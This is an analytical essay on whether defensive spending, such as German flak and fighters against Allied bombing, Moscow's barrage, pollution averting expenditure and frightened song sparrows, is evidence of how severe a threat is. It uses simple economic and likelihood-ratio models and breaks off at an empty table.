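# Defensive Spending as Evidence of a Threat's Effect

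## The inference and its terms

Defensive spending covers the money, people and materials a target uses to protect itself from a threat, and the output it gives up to do so. Historians, military planners and budget officials often treat this spending as evidence of the threat's effect. They reason that if a country rings its cities with anti-aircraft guns, enemy bombers must be hurting it, or would be without the guns. People make the same inference in arguments about counter-terrorism after 2001 and about the safeguards AI companies build around their models. Air war is the best case for examining the inference because both sides kept records and one side obtained the other's papers.

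Moscow in the summer of 1941 shows the difficulty. Colonel Guy Simmonds, a fire adviser to the British Home Office, spent seven weeks there during the German air raids. *Raids on Moscow* (1941), in the New Zealand newspaper the Wairarapa Times-Age, gives his account. There were 18 raids in six weeks, and he never saw a heavy one. The worst night brought six or seven fires, and some nights brought none. But the anti-aircraft barrage was "amazingly strong", and shell splinters rained on his roof.

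The raids may have failed, or their effect may have been to make the defenders deploy guns. Simmonds could not say why so little burned, but he thought it might have been because of the barrage or the very clear nights. The only time the Germans flew low, gunfire brought down 50 of them, which suggests that the guns worked mainly by keeping the bombers high.

Three weeks later a Moscow spokesman claimed that only 100 of 2,500 bombers had reached the city. He said the guns had shot down 60 aircraft in two months, according to *Moscow's Defence* (1941), a report in another New Zealand paper, the Dominion. That fits Simmonds's story only if nearly all 60 fell on that one night. By the spokesman's count, the defences shot down only about 170 of the 2,400 bombers that failed to arrive. The rest must have turned back, got lost or bombed something else, and people in Moscow were badly placed to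 know why.

### Two claims

Someone who points to the guns may be making either of two claims. The cost claim is that the guns are a cost of the raids, since the city would not have to pay for them if there were no bombers. The evidence claim is that the guns are a sign of how much harm the bombers do, or would do without the guns, since nobody would buy that much protection against a minor threat. The two are easy to confuse because the same guns are used to support both, but they need different support. The cost claim depends on what the guns and their crews would otherwise have done, while the evidence claim depends on whether the people who ordered the guns judged the danger well.

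An early official version of the argument from defensive spending concerns the German airships that raided Britain in the First World War. In a 1931 volume of the British official air history, reproduced by Electric Scotland, H. A. Jones conceded that the raids had comparatively little direct effect, but argued that they alone would have justified building the airships. By the end of 1916, Britain was keeping 17,341 officers and men at home for anti-aircraft defence. About 12,000 of them served guns and searchlights, and they "would have found a ready place" in France or another theatre. The direct losses look small by comparison. According to the Western Front Association's *The First Battle of Britain*, 118 German raids by airship and aeroplane killed 1,414 people over the whole war. The modern historian Ian Castle, in *The Bombing of London*, also counts keeping men, guns and squadrons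 in Britain among the aims the raids achieved. On the blog Defense and Freedom, Sven Ortmann extends the argument to the Second World War, contending that British night bombing helped the Allies most by making Germany defend itself.

The Home Office's *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* lists burglar alarms among the costs people bear in anticipation of crime, separately from the costs of crime itself. An amended table in the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* also puts "defensive expenditure" under anticipation. Alarms can be counted as a cost without being treated as evidence of crime's effect, since a street may have many alarms because it has many burglars or because an alarm salesman sold well there.

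Jones also records an episode that calls for caution in treating defensive spending as evidence of a threat's effect. Until the spring of 1916, British trains had to stop and goods yards had to go dark whenever a raid threatened. On 19 March, a brief raid on the Kent coast halted all traffic on the South-Eastern Railway and on every other line in and out of London. In April the authorities changed the rule to let passenger trains run at fifteen miles an hour and goods trains at ten. Alarms then caused less disruption, although the raiders were no less dangerous, so part of the earlier disruption was due to a bad rule.

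Public fear can also drive defensive spending. According to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog, ministers set up a rudimentary civil defence organisation in summer 1917 because they knew how the raids were affecting morale. Such fear may not be proportional to the damage.

### The terms, with numbers

In an invented example that helps to distinguish the quantities, a city faces a year of air raids. Its countermeasures are everything it does to prevent or reduce the harm, whether or not they cost money. All figures are in millions of pounds.

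| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended harm | The harm the threat would do if the target took no countermeasures | 100 |
| Residual damage | The harm that still occurs after countermeasures | 20 |
| Gross diversion | All the resources that the target assigns to defence against the threat | 30 |
| Net diversion | The value those resources would have had in their best other use, had the threat been absent | 18 |
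| Cost-exchange ratio | The defender's cost divided by the attacker's cost for the same engagement or campaign | 30 ÷ 15 = 2 |

Net diversion is lower than gross diversion here because some of the gunners are pensioners whom neither the army nor the factories wanted. But net diversion could also exceed gross diversion if the army is desperate for guns, because a gun that cost a thousand pounds may be worth much more than that at the front.

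Bomb damage alone puts the city's loss from the raids at 20. Adding net diversion brings it to 38, which is the best measure of the harm the raids actually do. Adding gross diversion instead gives 50, but this counts the pensioners' time as though it had been taken from other work. If the city did nothing to defend itself, the raids would cause a loss of 100. The defence therefore leaves the city 62 better off (100 less 38), even though an observer who sees only guns and light damage might call the guns a waste.

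Gross diversion includes more than a defence budget. In 1916 the ironworks of Cleveland, in the north of England, had orders to damp their blast furnaces whenever a raid warning came. Jones reports alarms in thirteen weeks of that year and a loss of 390,000 tons of pig-iron, about one-sixth of the district's annual output, which he attributes to the orders rather than to bombs. This loss counts as defensive spending even though it was not part of any ministry's budget. Some losses are harder to classify. Works managers came to expect that a fifth of their outside workers would stay away all day after a raid. This absence could be classed as a countermeasure or as residual damage, and the choice matters little as long as nobody counts it twice.

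The cost-exchange ratio of 2 means that the city pays two pounds for each pound the attacker pays. (The ratio would be 1.2 if it were based on net diversion, so it matters which cost a writer has used.) The ratio leaves out what the defence saves, and here 30 of spending prevents 80 of harm, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that the attacker is winning. Ortmann gives the modern example of Israel's Arrow interceptor, which reportedly costs more than the Scud missile it is meant to stop, and the defender would usually have to fire two. He still calls it a fallacy to compare the prices of munitions alone, and he is right, because the defender also loses whatever a Scud destroys if it gets through.

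One claim can hold when the other fails. Suppose the city's advisers expected 100 of harm and bought the same 30 of guns, but the enemy had far fewer bombers than they thought and could never have done more than 5 of harm. The cost claim holds because the guns still took 18 out of other uses, but the evidence claim fails because the spending reflects the advisers' mistake.

Now suppose the danger was as great as the advisers thought, but the army had no shells to spare for the guns, which would otherwise have stood in a depot all year. Nobody in the city knew this. The council accepted what it believed was a loss of 18 in value because it rightly expected 100 of harm. Its purchase is decent evidence of a serious threat, even though the net diversion was zero. The council's beliefs therefore matter a great deal to the evidence claim but don't affect the cost claim.

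### Strategic bombing, 1940 to 1945

The largest body of evidence comes from strategic bombing in the Second World War. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections*, describes strategic airpower as air attack meant to change an enemy's policy or win the war on its own, rather than to support an army. In practice this meant bombing cities, factories, railways and fuel plants, often far behind the front.

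Between the wars, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. He also thought defence was pointless because nobody would be able to find the bombers. If he had been right, a sensible government would have bought no guns or fighters, and there would have been no defensive spending against the worst possible harm. Radar, which Britain first tested in 1935, made it possible to find the bombers. Germany dropped about 40,000 tons of bombs on London during the Blitz of 1940–41 without putting the city out of action. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* gives the British death toll from bombing across the whole of the Second World War as 60,595.

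Britain began bombing German industry in May 1940. Its bombers soon flew mostly by night and did very little damage for two years. Sebastian Cox, head of the Royal Air Force (RAF) historical branch, writes in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that the Air Ministry directed the RAF's Bomber Command in February 1942 to concentrate on industrial cities. The American Eighth Air Force joined the offensive in August 1942, bombing particular industries by day. In the spring and early summer of 1944 both forces mainly supported the invasion of Normandy, and afterwards they attacked German oil, railways and cities until the end of the war.

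American and British teams then assessed the results. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas and questioned thousands of people. Britain's team, the British Bombing Survey Unit, was much smaller. According to the American summary report, the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, killed some 300,000 German civilians, and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of Germany's dwellings. They lost more than 40,000 aircraft.

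Simmonds saw many guns and little damage in Moscow, but elsewhere in the war both heavily and lightly defended places were badly damaged. The synthetic oil plant at Leuna had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, yet the Survey found that its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Reducing it that far took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs. Dresden had few guns in February 1945, because Germany had moved much of the city's defence to the country's oil refineries, and the raid killed an estimated 25,000 people. Cox adds that a similar force attacked Chemnitz the next day with the same technique but in worse weather, and largely failed. The number of guns alone would have been a poor guide to the damage in any of these places.

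### Who draws the inference

An attacker knows what it has spent and lost, and it can see how hard the enemy shoots back, but it sees much less of the damage its bombs do. In August 1941 a British official's study, the Butt Report, found that only one in five of the aircraft sent out had bombed within five miles of its target in Germany. Cox contrasts this with the gross optimism of the crews' own reports. Bomber Command was also under political pressure in 1942 to show a return on its resources, and Cox thinks the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne that May was meant as much to impress Whitehall as to damage the city. A force in that position has reason to count the enemy's guns as evidence of its effect, since they are visible even when the damage is disappointing.

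The defender knows its residual damage and its own budget, and it has the best idea of what else its gunners could be doing. It has to guess the attacker's strength and intentions, and it can guess too low as well as too high. In 1941 the chief of the German air staff, General Jeschonnek, opposed an increase in fighter production, arguing that he would not know what to do with more than 360 a month. By the Survey's figures, the RAF dropped 46,000 tons of bombs that year and 676,000 in 1944. Anyone who had used Germany's modest fighter programme of 1941 to measure the danger would have badly underestimated the bombing to come. A defender that speaks in public, like the Moscow spokesman, also has its own reasons to say that the guns are working.

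Later historians can read both sides' files and have less at stake. In *The effectiveness of the bombing*, the historian Tami Biddle says that airmen exaggerated their early case for bombing, partly because the American air force wanted independence from the army, and that economic historians such as Adam Tooze have since gone through the German records. But the files have gaps, so even the size of the defensive effort can be in doubt. The American surveyors could not enter Russian-held territory, and they found some of the papers in barns, in a hen house and in two coffins. They never established what became of the thousands of fighters that German factories delivered in the summer of 1944. Only a minority appeared in combat, and the Survey acknowledged that some might have existed only in inflated production figures.

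None of these observers sees undefended harm, because the target did defend itself. The nearest substitute is a place without guns, such as Dresden, but such places are not a fair sample of the ones Germany protected, because Germany had moved their guns to the refineries, where it wanted them more. The alternative is to start from the decision to spend and ask how large a danger would have made the spending worthwhile to the people paying.

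## When defensive spending reveals harm: the economic model

A target that chooses its own level of defence should stop spending when another pound would prevent less than a pound of harm. Someone who knows what it spent can then infer how much harm it expected, given a rule for how well defence works. A convenient rule is that each extra pound removes the same fraction of the remaining harm.

Suppose a city would suffer £100 million of harm if it had no defences, and each £1 million it spends on guns removes about 5 per cent of the remaining harm. The first million saves £4.9 million, and each further million saves a little less because there is less harm left to remove. The 32nd saves £1.04 million, but the 33rd saves only £0.98 million, which is less than it costs, so a careful city stops after about £32 million. It still suffers about £20 million of damage.

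### The model

Let H be undefended harm, d defensive spending, and k the effectiveness of the defence, which is 0.05 for this city. Residual damage is H·exp(−kd), which starts at H and shrinks towards zero as spending rises. The target picks d to make its total loss as small as possible:

total loss = d + H·exp(−kd)

One more pound of spending adds a pound to the first term and takes about kH·exp(−kd) pounds off the second. The loss is smallest where those two amounts are equal, which means that exp(−kd) = 1/(kH). Taking logarithms gives the spending:

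d = ln(kH)/k

Residual damage is then H × 1/(kH), or simply 1/k.

This only works if kH is greater than 1. The quantity kH is what the first pound saves, and if the first pound saves less than a pound, no later one will do better. The target then spends nothing and suffers the whole of H. (Strictly, d is net diversion as the target sees it, since a sensible target cares about what it gives up and not about the figure in the ledger.)

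| Case | H | k | Spending | Residual damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guns | 100 | 0.05 | 32.2 | 20 | 52.2 |
| Ordinary guns, twice the threat | 200 | 0.05 | 46.1 | 20 | 66.1 |
| Feeble guns | 100 | 0.008 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Excellent guns | 100 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary guns, mistaken city | 10 (believed 1,000) | 0.05 | 78.2 | 0.2 | 78.4 |

When the threat doubles from 100 to 200, residual damage stays at 20. The city buys more guns until the last pound spent again prevents a pound of damage, and with this curve that always happens at the same level of damage. An observer who counted only wrecked buildings would think the two threats equal, but the larger one leaves the city 13.9 worse off, all of it in extra spending. Real defences won't follow this curve exactly, but damage can also stay flat under many other curves as the threat grows.

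Spending is a poor guide to the threat if nobody knows how well the defence works. If the undefended harm is 100 in every case, the city spends nothing on feeble guns, 32.2 on ordinary ones and 7.8 on excellent ones. It would spend the most, about 37, on guns slightly worse than ordinary ones. A city that spends nothing may therefore face a trivial threat or a terrible one that nobody can stop, such as the V-2, a German rocket that could not be intercepted in flight.

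The mistaken city believes it faces harm of 1,000, when the enemy could do 10 at most. It should have bought no guns, but it buys them and loses 78.4, nearly eight times the most harm the enemy could have done.

Experience may not correct the mistake. The city expected damage of 20 and suffered 0.2, so it could conclude that the enemy was weak. But if it keeps its estimate of 1,000, the same result implies that its guns are more than twice as effective as it thought (k of about 0.11 rather than 0.05). The officers in charge of the guns will probably prefer that explanation. Colonel Simmonds had the same difficulty in Moscow.

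### Working backwards from the spending

The safest inference relies only on the fact that the city could have spent nothing and borne the full harm, so it doesn't require the curve or k. If the city chose to spend 32.2 and expected to suffer 20 anyway, it must have thought that doing nothing would lead to at least 52.2 of harm. An observer who knows only the spending can still say that the city expected at least 32.2 of harm if it did nothing.

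An observer who assumes the exponential curve can rearrange the formula for spending to get H = exp(kd)/k. For any k, H is at least about 2.72 times the spending, so a city that spends 32.2 must have expected harm of at least 87.5. If the observer can also measure the damage, k is 1 divided by the damage, and the formula gives the correct H of 100.

That last step is very sensitive to errors in measuring the damage, though. In the case of the excellent guns, the city spends 7.8 and suffers 2. An observer who mistakes the damage for 1 would calculate an undefended harm of 2,500, and one who mistakes it for 3 would get 41. Nobody measures bomb damage accurately enough to rule out such errors. The cruder bound is more reliable because it only requires that the city preferred its defence to doing nothing.

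Even the cruder bound applies only to the harm the city *expected*. For the mistaken city, this lower bound is 78.2, which fairly reflects what the city feared but is far more harm than the enemy could do.

### Averting expenditure

Environmental economists faced the same problem when they tried to value clean air and water, which have no market price. People do buy soap, house paint, air filters and bottled water to protect themselves from pollution. Economists call this spending averting expenditure. They hope to use it to estimate willingness to pay, the most money people would give up for less pollution.

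The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 2024 *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* use the same stopping rule as the model. A person keeps taking protective action until the cost of a little more equals what the extra reduction in risk is worth to them. The guidelines divide willingness to pay for a small improvement into changes in averting expenditure, changes in spending to mitigate the effects, lost time, and pain and suffering. Analysts can in principle observe all of these except pain and suffering, so the sum of the observable parts is a lower bound on willingness to pay.

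If the threat disappeared completely, the city with ordinary guns would save the 32.2 it spends and the 20 of damage it suffers, so removing the threat is worth 52.2 to it. Spending alone understates that value, and can't overstate it as long as the city judged correctly and bought the guns for no other purpose.

Most policies reduce a hazard without eliminating it. *Averting Expenditure and the Cost of Pollution* (Courant and Porter, 1981) showed that the resulting fall in defensive spending can be too low or too high as a measure of such a policy's benefit, and can even have the wrong sign.

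In the first model, people with identical tastes live in places with different air quality. They care about cleanliness, which soap and clean air produce together, and about the other things they can buy. Because they can move freely, they must be equally well off everywhere, so incomes must be lower where the air is cleaner. The income people give up to live in slightly cleaner air is their willingness to pay for it.

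Better air makes each unit of cleanliness cheaper. The benefit to a household is the money it saves on the amount of cleanliness it was already buying. But the household also buys more cleanliness at the lower price, so its soap bill falls by less than that saving, and the fall in spending is a lower bound on the benefit. If households respond strongly enough to the lower price, their soap bills go up, and an economist who looked only at the bills would conclude that cleaner air had made them worse off. Similarly, when a city with feeble guns acquires ordinary ones, its spending rises from nothing to 32.2, although its total loss falls from 100 to 52.2.

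The measure can also overstate the harm. Courant and Porter point out that people in dirtier places may end up cleaner than people elsewhere because they take more thorough precautions. Suppose a filter costs 40 a year and makes any water perfectly clean. One town has slightly cloudy water, which does 20 of harm a year, and its residents put up with it. Another has foul water that would do 100 of harm, so it buys the filter. The second town spends 40 more than the first but is only 20 worse off, because the first still bears 20 of harm from its water. In Courant and Porter's version, this happens when soap does enough more good in dirty air than in clean air. They said it was hard to tell how often that happens in practice.

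In the exponential model, residual damage is the same whether the threat is 100 or 200, so the extra spending of 13.9 equals the extra loss. Extra spending would understate the loss if a larger threat also left more damage, and overstate it if a larger threat left less. Courant and Porter's second model adds the unpleasantness of dirty air itself, which soap can't remove. In that model, economists need to know people's tastes as well as what soap can do to tell whether the fall in spending is too high or too low.

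One remedy is to calculate how much less the target could spend and still keep its damage at the level it was before the hazard shrank. This saving is a lower bound on the target's benefit, because the target could keep the money and would change its defences further only if that left it better off still. *Averting Behavior and Policy Evaluation* (1995) uses savings of this kind to bound the welfare effects when the outcomes of exposure are uncertain. *Evaluating the benefits of non-marginal reductions in pollution* (Bartik, 1988) considers the use of defensive spending to value large reductions, and *Valuing the benefits of health and safety regulation* (Harrington and Portney, 1987) considers the benefits of safety rules.

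The remedy requires knowing how the defence works. A budget shows what the target spent, but the calculation requires what it would have had to spend under a smaller threat. *Averting Behavior and Policy Evaluation* therefore concludes that evaluating a policy requires estimates of the protective technology. The bound may also be too low to be useful. If the town's water goes from foul to merely cloudy, the town still needs the filter to keep its water perfectly clean, so the saving at constant damage is zero, while the true benefit is 20.

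Even when a hazard disappears completely, spending can exceed the value of removing it. The most common reason is that the protective good has other benefits. EPA's examples are air conditioners, which cool a room as well as filtering its air, and bottled water, which may taste better. If a household pays £500 for an air conditioner and would have paid £400 for the cooling alone, only £100 of the spending is due to pollution. The price can also be too low a measure if the good has unwanted side effects. If a cyclist finds a helmet uncomfortable, for example, its price doesn't include that discomfort.

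Sunk costs also complicate the inference from spending to harm. Suppose a city once spent 30 on deep shelters that now cost 1 a year to maintain. If the enemy disarms tomorrow, the city saves the upkeep and any damage it was still suffering, but it doesn't get the 30 back, so the 30 shouldn't be counted as a benefit of peace. The shelters are still evidence of how dangerous the enemy looked when the city built them. And because the city has already paid for them, a small defence budget this year is only weak evidence that the threat is small.

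The bound also fails when people misjudge the danger. EPA warns that people tend to overestimate risks that are very small, novel or unfamiliar, and critics of counter-terrorism spending after 2001 make a similar complaint. EPA suggests that analysts may need to survey people about the risk they think they are avoiding. An economist can then put a price on a given reduction in perceived risk, but the survey can't show whether the danger is real.

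### A measured case: ozone and medicine

Deschenes, Greenstone and Shapiro (2017), in *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality*, measured how much of the benefit of cleaner air came from lower defensive spending. They studied an American market in emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone. The government capped total emissions and let firms trade permits. According to *Accounting for defensive investments in demand for air quality*, a summary by the California research group emLab, the market covered more than 2,500 electricity generating units and industrial boilers between 2003 and 2008. It ran only from May to September because ozone is a summer problem.

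That schedule let the economists compare states inside the market with states outside it, the years before 2003 with the years after, and summer with winter. If people in the participating states bought less medicine because cheaper drugs had come on sale, winter purchases should have changed too. A run of mild summers across the country would have affected the other states as well. The economists subtracted both kinds of change to isolate what happened only in the participating states in summer once the market was running. An unrelated change in the same states and summers could still mislead them, but it would have to be unusual.

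NOx emissions were nearly 40 per cent lower in 2005–2007, with almost all of the reduction in the summer months. Greenstone told the American Economic Association's *How much is clean air worth?* (2017) that average ozone fell by about 6 per cent and the number of high-ozone days by 40 per cent. Spending on medicines fell by about 1.6 per cent, or $800 million a year, across 19 states. About 2,000 fewer people died each summer, and Deschenes and colleagues value this benefit at $1.3 billion a year. They estimate that defensive spending makes up more than a third of willingness to pay for the reduction in NOx.

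That share depends heavily on the value of a death avoided. Dividing $1.3 billion by 2,000 deaths gives about $650,000 per death. At $2 million per death, the saving on medicines would be about a sixth of the total. The $800 million saving doesn't depend on this value, and it is large enough to show that counting only deaths would have missed a real benefit.

The result also contradicts the exponential model, in which a smaller threat lowers spending but leaves damage unchanged. Here both spending and damage fell, and on the economists' figures the fall in deaths was the larger benefit. People may not have known that ozone was endangering them, or may have had no good way to protect themselves from the worst of it.

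This is about as good as evidence for the cost claim gets, because the threat shrank under a rule that the people buying the medicine didn't control, and the economists could see what those people stopped buying. Historians of bombing have no comparable case, such as a group of cities where a law stopped the raids every winter.

### Defence without a threat: the sparrow experiment

An experiment on birds prevented nest predation to separate what birds lose by defending themselves from what they lose to predators. Zanette, White and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived predation risk reduces the number of offspring songbirds produce per year*, studied wild song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia. These birds normally lose at least half their offspring to predators. The researchers put electric fencing and netting around every nest in the experiment. They also filmed the nests continuously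 to see what happened to every egg and nestling, and found that predators took none.

They then played recordings through loudspeakers. Twelve females heard predators, including raccoons, hawks and owls, and another twelve heard harmless animals such as geese, seals and hummingbirds. The biologists matched the sounds as closely as possible in pitch, pairing a raven's caw with a goose's honk, for instance. Throughout the 130-day breeding season, they alternated four days of recordings, played every few minutes day and night, with four days of silence.

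The females that heard predators produced 40 per cent fewer offspring in the year. They laid fewer eggs, more of their eggs failed to hatch, and more of their nestlings died. With only 24 birds, the evidence for each of these differences is modest (p-values between 0.02 and 0.04), but the difference in total offspring is very unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.001).

The birds' precautions help explain the loss. Females that heard predators nested in denser, thornier vegetation and fled sooner when a person approached. They sat on their eggs for shorter periods and took longer breaks, and the parents brought food less often. Their broods weighed less, and the nestlings cooled faster when the mother was off the nest. These precautions are defensive spending in the broad sense, because the birds gave up warmth and food for their young to try to keep safe. They gained nothing from it, since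 the fences had already made the nests safe.

The birds were in much the same position as the mistaken city, except that the biologists had deliberately caused their mistake. Schneier (2011), in *Feeling vs. Reality of Security in Sparrows*, notes that the birds have fewer surviving offspring if they feel insecure, whether or not they are. The cost claim therefore holds for the sparrows, but the evidence claim fails, because anyone who inferred from the birds' behaviour that predators were raiding one group of nests more than the other would have been wrong.

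Outside the experiment, a hawk's call usually means there is a hawk, and thorny bushes presumably save some nests, so the result doesn't show that sparrows are too timid. The fences prevented the biologists from measuring that benefit. The 40 per cent figure measures only the harm from the additional alarm, not all the harm from fear, because both groups also heard the islands' real predators.

The biologist Jeremy Yoder raises a different doubt in *Frightened birds make bad parents*. Yoder observes that the response is short-term and that many prey animals may be able to offset it by changing their behaviour in other ways. Later work by the same group makes that less likely for these birds. Hakai Magazine's *The Transgenerational Cost of Fear* describes a further experiment on the islands, in which the sound of predators alone reduced sparrow numbers for generations. The Wildlife Society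 reports that extra food had done little for breeding in areas with many predators, which Zanette attributed to the birds being too busy watching for danger to use it.

### Spending as evidence: the likelihood ratio

Heavy defence can still be evidence of a severe threat, even though the sparrows show that it can occur with no threat at all. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs under a severe threat than under a mild one. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the spending if the threat is severe divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is mild. Multiplying the observer's initial odds of a severe threat rather than a mild one by this ratio gives the updated odds.

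Suppose an observer thinks a threat is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that targets spend heavily in 80 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild ones. Heavy spending is then twice as likely when the threat is severe, so observing it moves the odds of a severe threat from even to 2 to 1, and the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. This is useful evidence but far from proof. An observer who started at 10 per cent would end at only 18 per cent.

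With the same figures, light spending is the stronger evidence. It occurs in 20 per cent of severe cases and 60 per cent of mild ones, so the odds of a severe threat fall to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

The model helps explain why the ratio might be so low. If all cities had ordinary guns, judged the danger correctly and bore all the harm themselves, a city facing harm of 200 would spend 46.1 and one facing harm of 10 would spend nothing, so anyone who saw the guns would know the threat was serious. Targets that exaggerate mild threats weaken this evidence. If they spent heavily in 60 per cent of mild cases instead of 40, the probability of a serious threat, given heavy spending, would be 57 per cent.

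Severe threats that nobody can stop have a similar effect. Suppose that half of all severe threats have no workable countermeasure, and that targets spend heavily against 80 per cent of the rest. Heavy spending then occurs in 40 per cent of severe cases, the same as in mild ones, so an observer can't use it to tell the two apart. Spending also depends on how much of the harm would fall on the party paying for the defence. A city that bore only a twentieth of a harm of 200 would behave as though it faced a harm of 10, and buy no guns. This makes AI companies' safety budgets harder to interpret, because much of the harm could fall on other people.

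Heavy spending by several targets is stronger evidence than heavy spending by one, provided they decided independently. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each, heavy spending by two independent cities would raise the probability of a severe threat from 50 to 80 per cent. If both relied on the same intelligence estimate, the second city's spending would add little evidence, since an error in the estimate would have misled both. An observer who already knows everything the cities knew, including the estimate, learns nothing more about the enemy from their budgets.

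## What bombing made Germany spend on air defence

By 1944 air defence in Germany employed 889,000 people and took a third of German-built artillery. In January of that year 68 per cent of the country's fighters were in the west, facing the British and American bombers. Posters quote these figures from the historian Richard Overy in RyanCrierie's *Effects of Strategic Bombardment on Germany*, a thread on a wargaming forum, and all of them are for gross rather than net diversion.

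### Guns and shells

Much of what English-language writers report about the cost of German anti-aircraft artillery, or flak, comes from a history by Edward Westermann, who rejects the common view that flak wasted men and materials. His figures mostly circulate second-hand. Ehlers cites those for early 1940 and early 1943 in *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, a defence of Bomber Command's record. The forum poster stg 44 (2020) quotes those for late 1941 in *Der Alte Fritz on O'Brien's How the War was Won*, and RyanCrierie's thread covers 1944.

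| Period | Flak's share of weapons spending | Flak's share of ammunition | Heavy flak guns in Germany | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 1940 | 14% | – | 1,700 | Ehlers |
| July–September 1941 | 19% | 34% | – | stg 44 |
| October–December 1941 | 24% | 35% | – | stg 44 |
| January–March 1943 | 29% | – | 4,500 | Ehlers |
| 1944 | 23–25% | 20% (from Overy) | – | RyanCrierie |

Ehlers's percentages look more like shares of the weapons budget than shares of all war production, as he describes them. His description is hard to believe because aircraft alone took about 40 per cent of German military spending between 1942 and 1944, which would leave 31 per cent for tanks, submarines, ammunition and every other kind of gun. stg 44 describes the 1941 figures as shares of the weapons budget, and a poster in RyanCrierie's thread explains the 1944 budget as guns and ammunition. Flak's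 share of the whole war effort was therefore well below a quarter.

At the end of 1941, when most British bombers were still missing their targets, Germany was already spending about a quarter of its weapons budget on flak. The share was about the same in 1944, although the RAF dropped nearly fifteen times the 1941 tonnage that year and the Americans had joined in. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) cites an index of German war production that tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. If weapons spending grew at the same rate, a steady quarter of it would have bought about three times as much flak. The real growth was probably smaller, because the index was meant to flatter Albert Speer, the armaments minister.

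At least one of Ehlers's gun counts must be wrong. He puts the 4,500 heavy guns in Germany at 55 per cent of all those the armed forces had. Adding lighter guns, he gets 11,000 in Germany out of 15,000, or 73 per cent. But the first share implies about 8,200 heavy guns altogether, which leaves about 6,800 lighter ones, and 6,500 of those would have been in Germany. The armies in Russia and North Africa can hardly have managed with the remaining 300 light guns between them.

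Ehlers also says that Germany could have sent another 13,500 guns to the front, which is more than it had at home. His total includes guns that Germany might have built without its steel shortages. Insofar as bombing caused those shortages, the unbuilt guns are bomb damage and shouldn't be counted as resources used by air defence.

### Fighters, people and factories

German fighters moved west quickly. Ehlers reports that 60 per cent of the German air force's strength was in the east in the summer of 1942, and 36 per cent a year later. By then only 21 per cent of the fighters were in the east, and by January 1944 only 17 per cent, which matches Overy's figure. Hollis (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Combined Bomber Offensive*, a paper by a US Air Force major at staff college, counts almost 800 fighters facing the bombers and 475 in the east. His ratio is less than two to one, while Overy's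 shares give four to one. Hollis gives no date for the count, so it is hard to know whether the two conflict.

According to Harrison and Voth, more than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters. Not all of these fighters were a response to strategic bombing, because armies need fighters too, and Germany would have kept some in the west anyway in case of an invasion of France.

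Estimates of the number of people working in German air defence range from 889,000 to more than two million. Ehlers gives a million men manning the guns, and Allyn Vannoy, on the Warfare History Network, gives more than a million men and women in flak units. Hollis gives over two million soldiers and civilians in anti-aircraft defence and another million repairing damage. His two million probably includes civil defence. Speer put the number engaged in air raid precautions and bomb repair in 1944 at between 1 and 1.5 million, and adding that to Overy's 889,000 gives between 1.9 and 2.4 million. If Hollis's two million was reached this way, it already includes the repair workers he lists separately.

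Headcounts are also a poor guide to how heavy the bombing was. By 1941 Britain had 700,000 full-time and 1.5 million part-time workers in its air raid precautions and emergency services, even though far fewer bombs fell on Britain than later fell on Germany.

According to Harrison and Voth, Speer also testified that air defence in 1944 took between a fifth and a half of German output of armaments, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic goods. Hollis gives 30 per cent of guns, 20 per cent of heavy ammunition, a third of optical output and half of electrical engineering. These figures fall within Speer's range, but they may well come from him, in which case they don't confirm it. Optical output would include gun sights, and electrical engineering would include radar. None of these shares separates searchlights from the rest. They also leave out the concrete in air-raid shelters, so total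 spending on air defence would be higher.

Speer had reasons to slant his account. He was a prisoner, and Ehlers suspects he was trying to please his American interrogators when he said that American bombing had done more damage than British. A large diversion to air defence also helped him explain why his record output hadn't saved the armies at the front. Harrison and Voth find it hard to name any German source with a clear reason to tell the truth. Speer's shares for guns and ammunition are still close to the quarter of the weapons budget that Westermann attributes to flak, but his figure for electronics has no such support.

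Dispersing factories also used up materials and reduced output. In the twelve months to November 1944 Germany relocated 4,100 factories, which took more than 70 per cent of the available construction materials, according to Harrison and Voth. Ehlers cites the German historian Horst Boog, who found that the aircraft industry went from 30 large factories to around 700 small shops. The small shops were less efficient and depended more on the railways. According to German sources, dispersal cut the possible supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

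Repair work is harder to classify. In Berlin alone, 9,000 people a day repaired bomb damage in 1944, a total of 2.7 million working days. Their work can count as part of the defence or as a measure of the damage, but adding the wages of people rebuilding a house to the value lost when it was wrecked would count the same damage twice.

The same problem affects a well-known estimate by Speer's ministry. In January 1945 its officials calculated that, because of the bombing, Germany had built 42 per cent fewer lorries, 35 per cent fewer tanks and 31 per cent fewer aircraft in 1944 than it could have. That shortfall already includes losses from dispersal, so adding those losses to it would overstate the total. Ehlers converts the percentages into 55,000 additional aircraft, but that figure looks like the total Germany might have built. Germany built 39,807 aircraft in 1944, and if that was 31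 per cent below what was possible, the shortfall was about 18,000.

### From gross to net

Only some of the 889,000 people in air defence could have fought at the front. Ehlers says that many gunners were too old or too young for combat. A poster in RyanCrierie's thread who has read Westermann says that late in the war the flak was largely manned by auxiliaries, most of them unfit for the front. Neither gives numbers for these groups, so the breakdown below is invented. It values each person relative to a soldier at the front, who counts as 1.

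| Group | People | Value elsewhere, per person | Net diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
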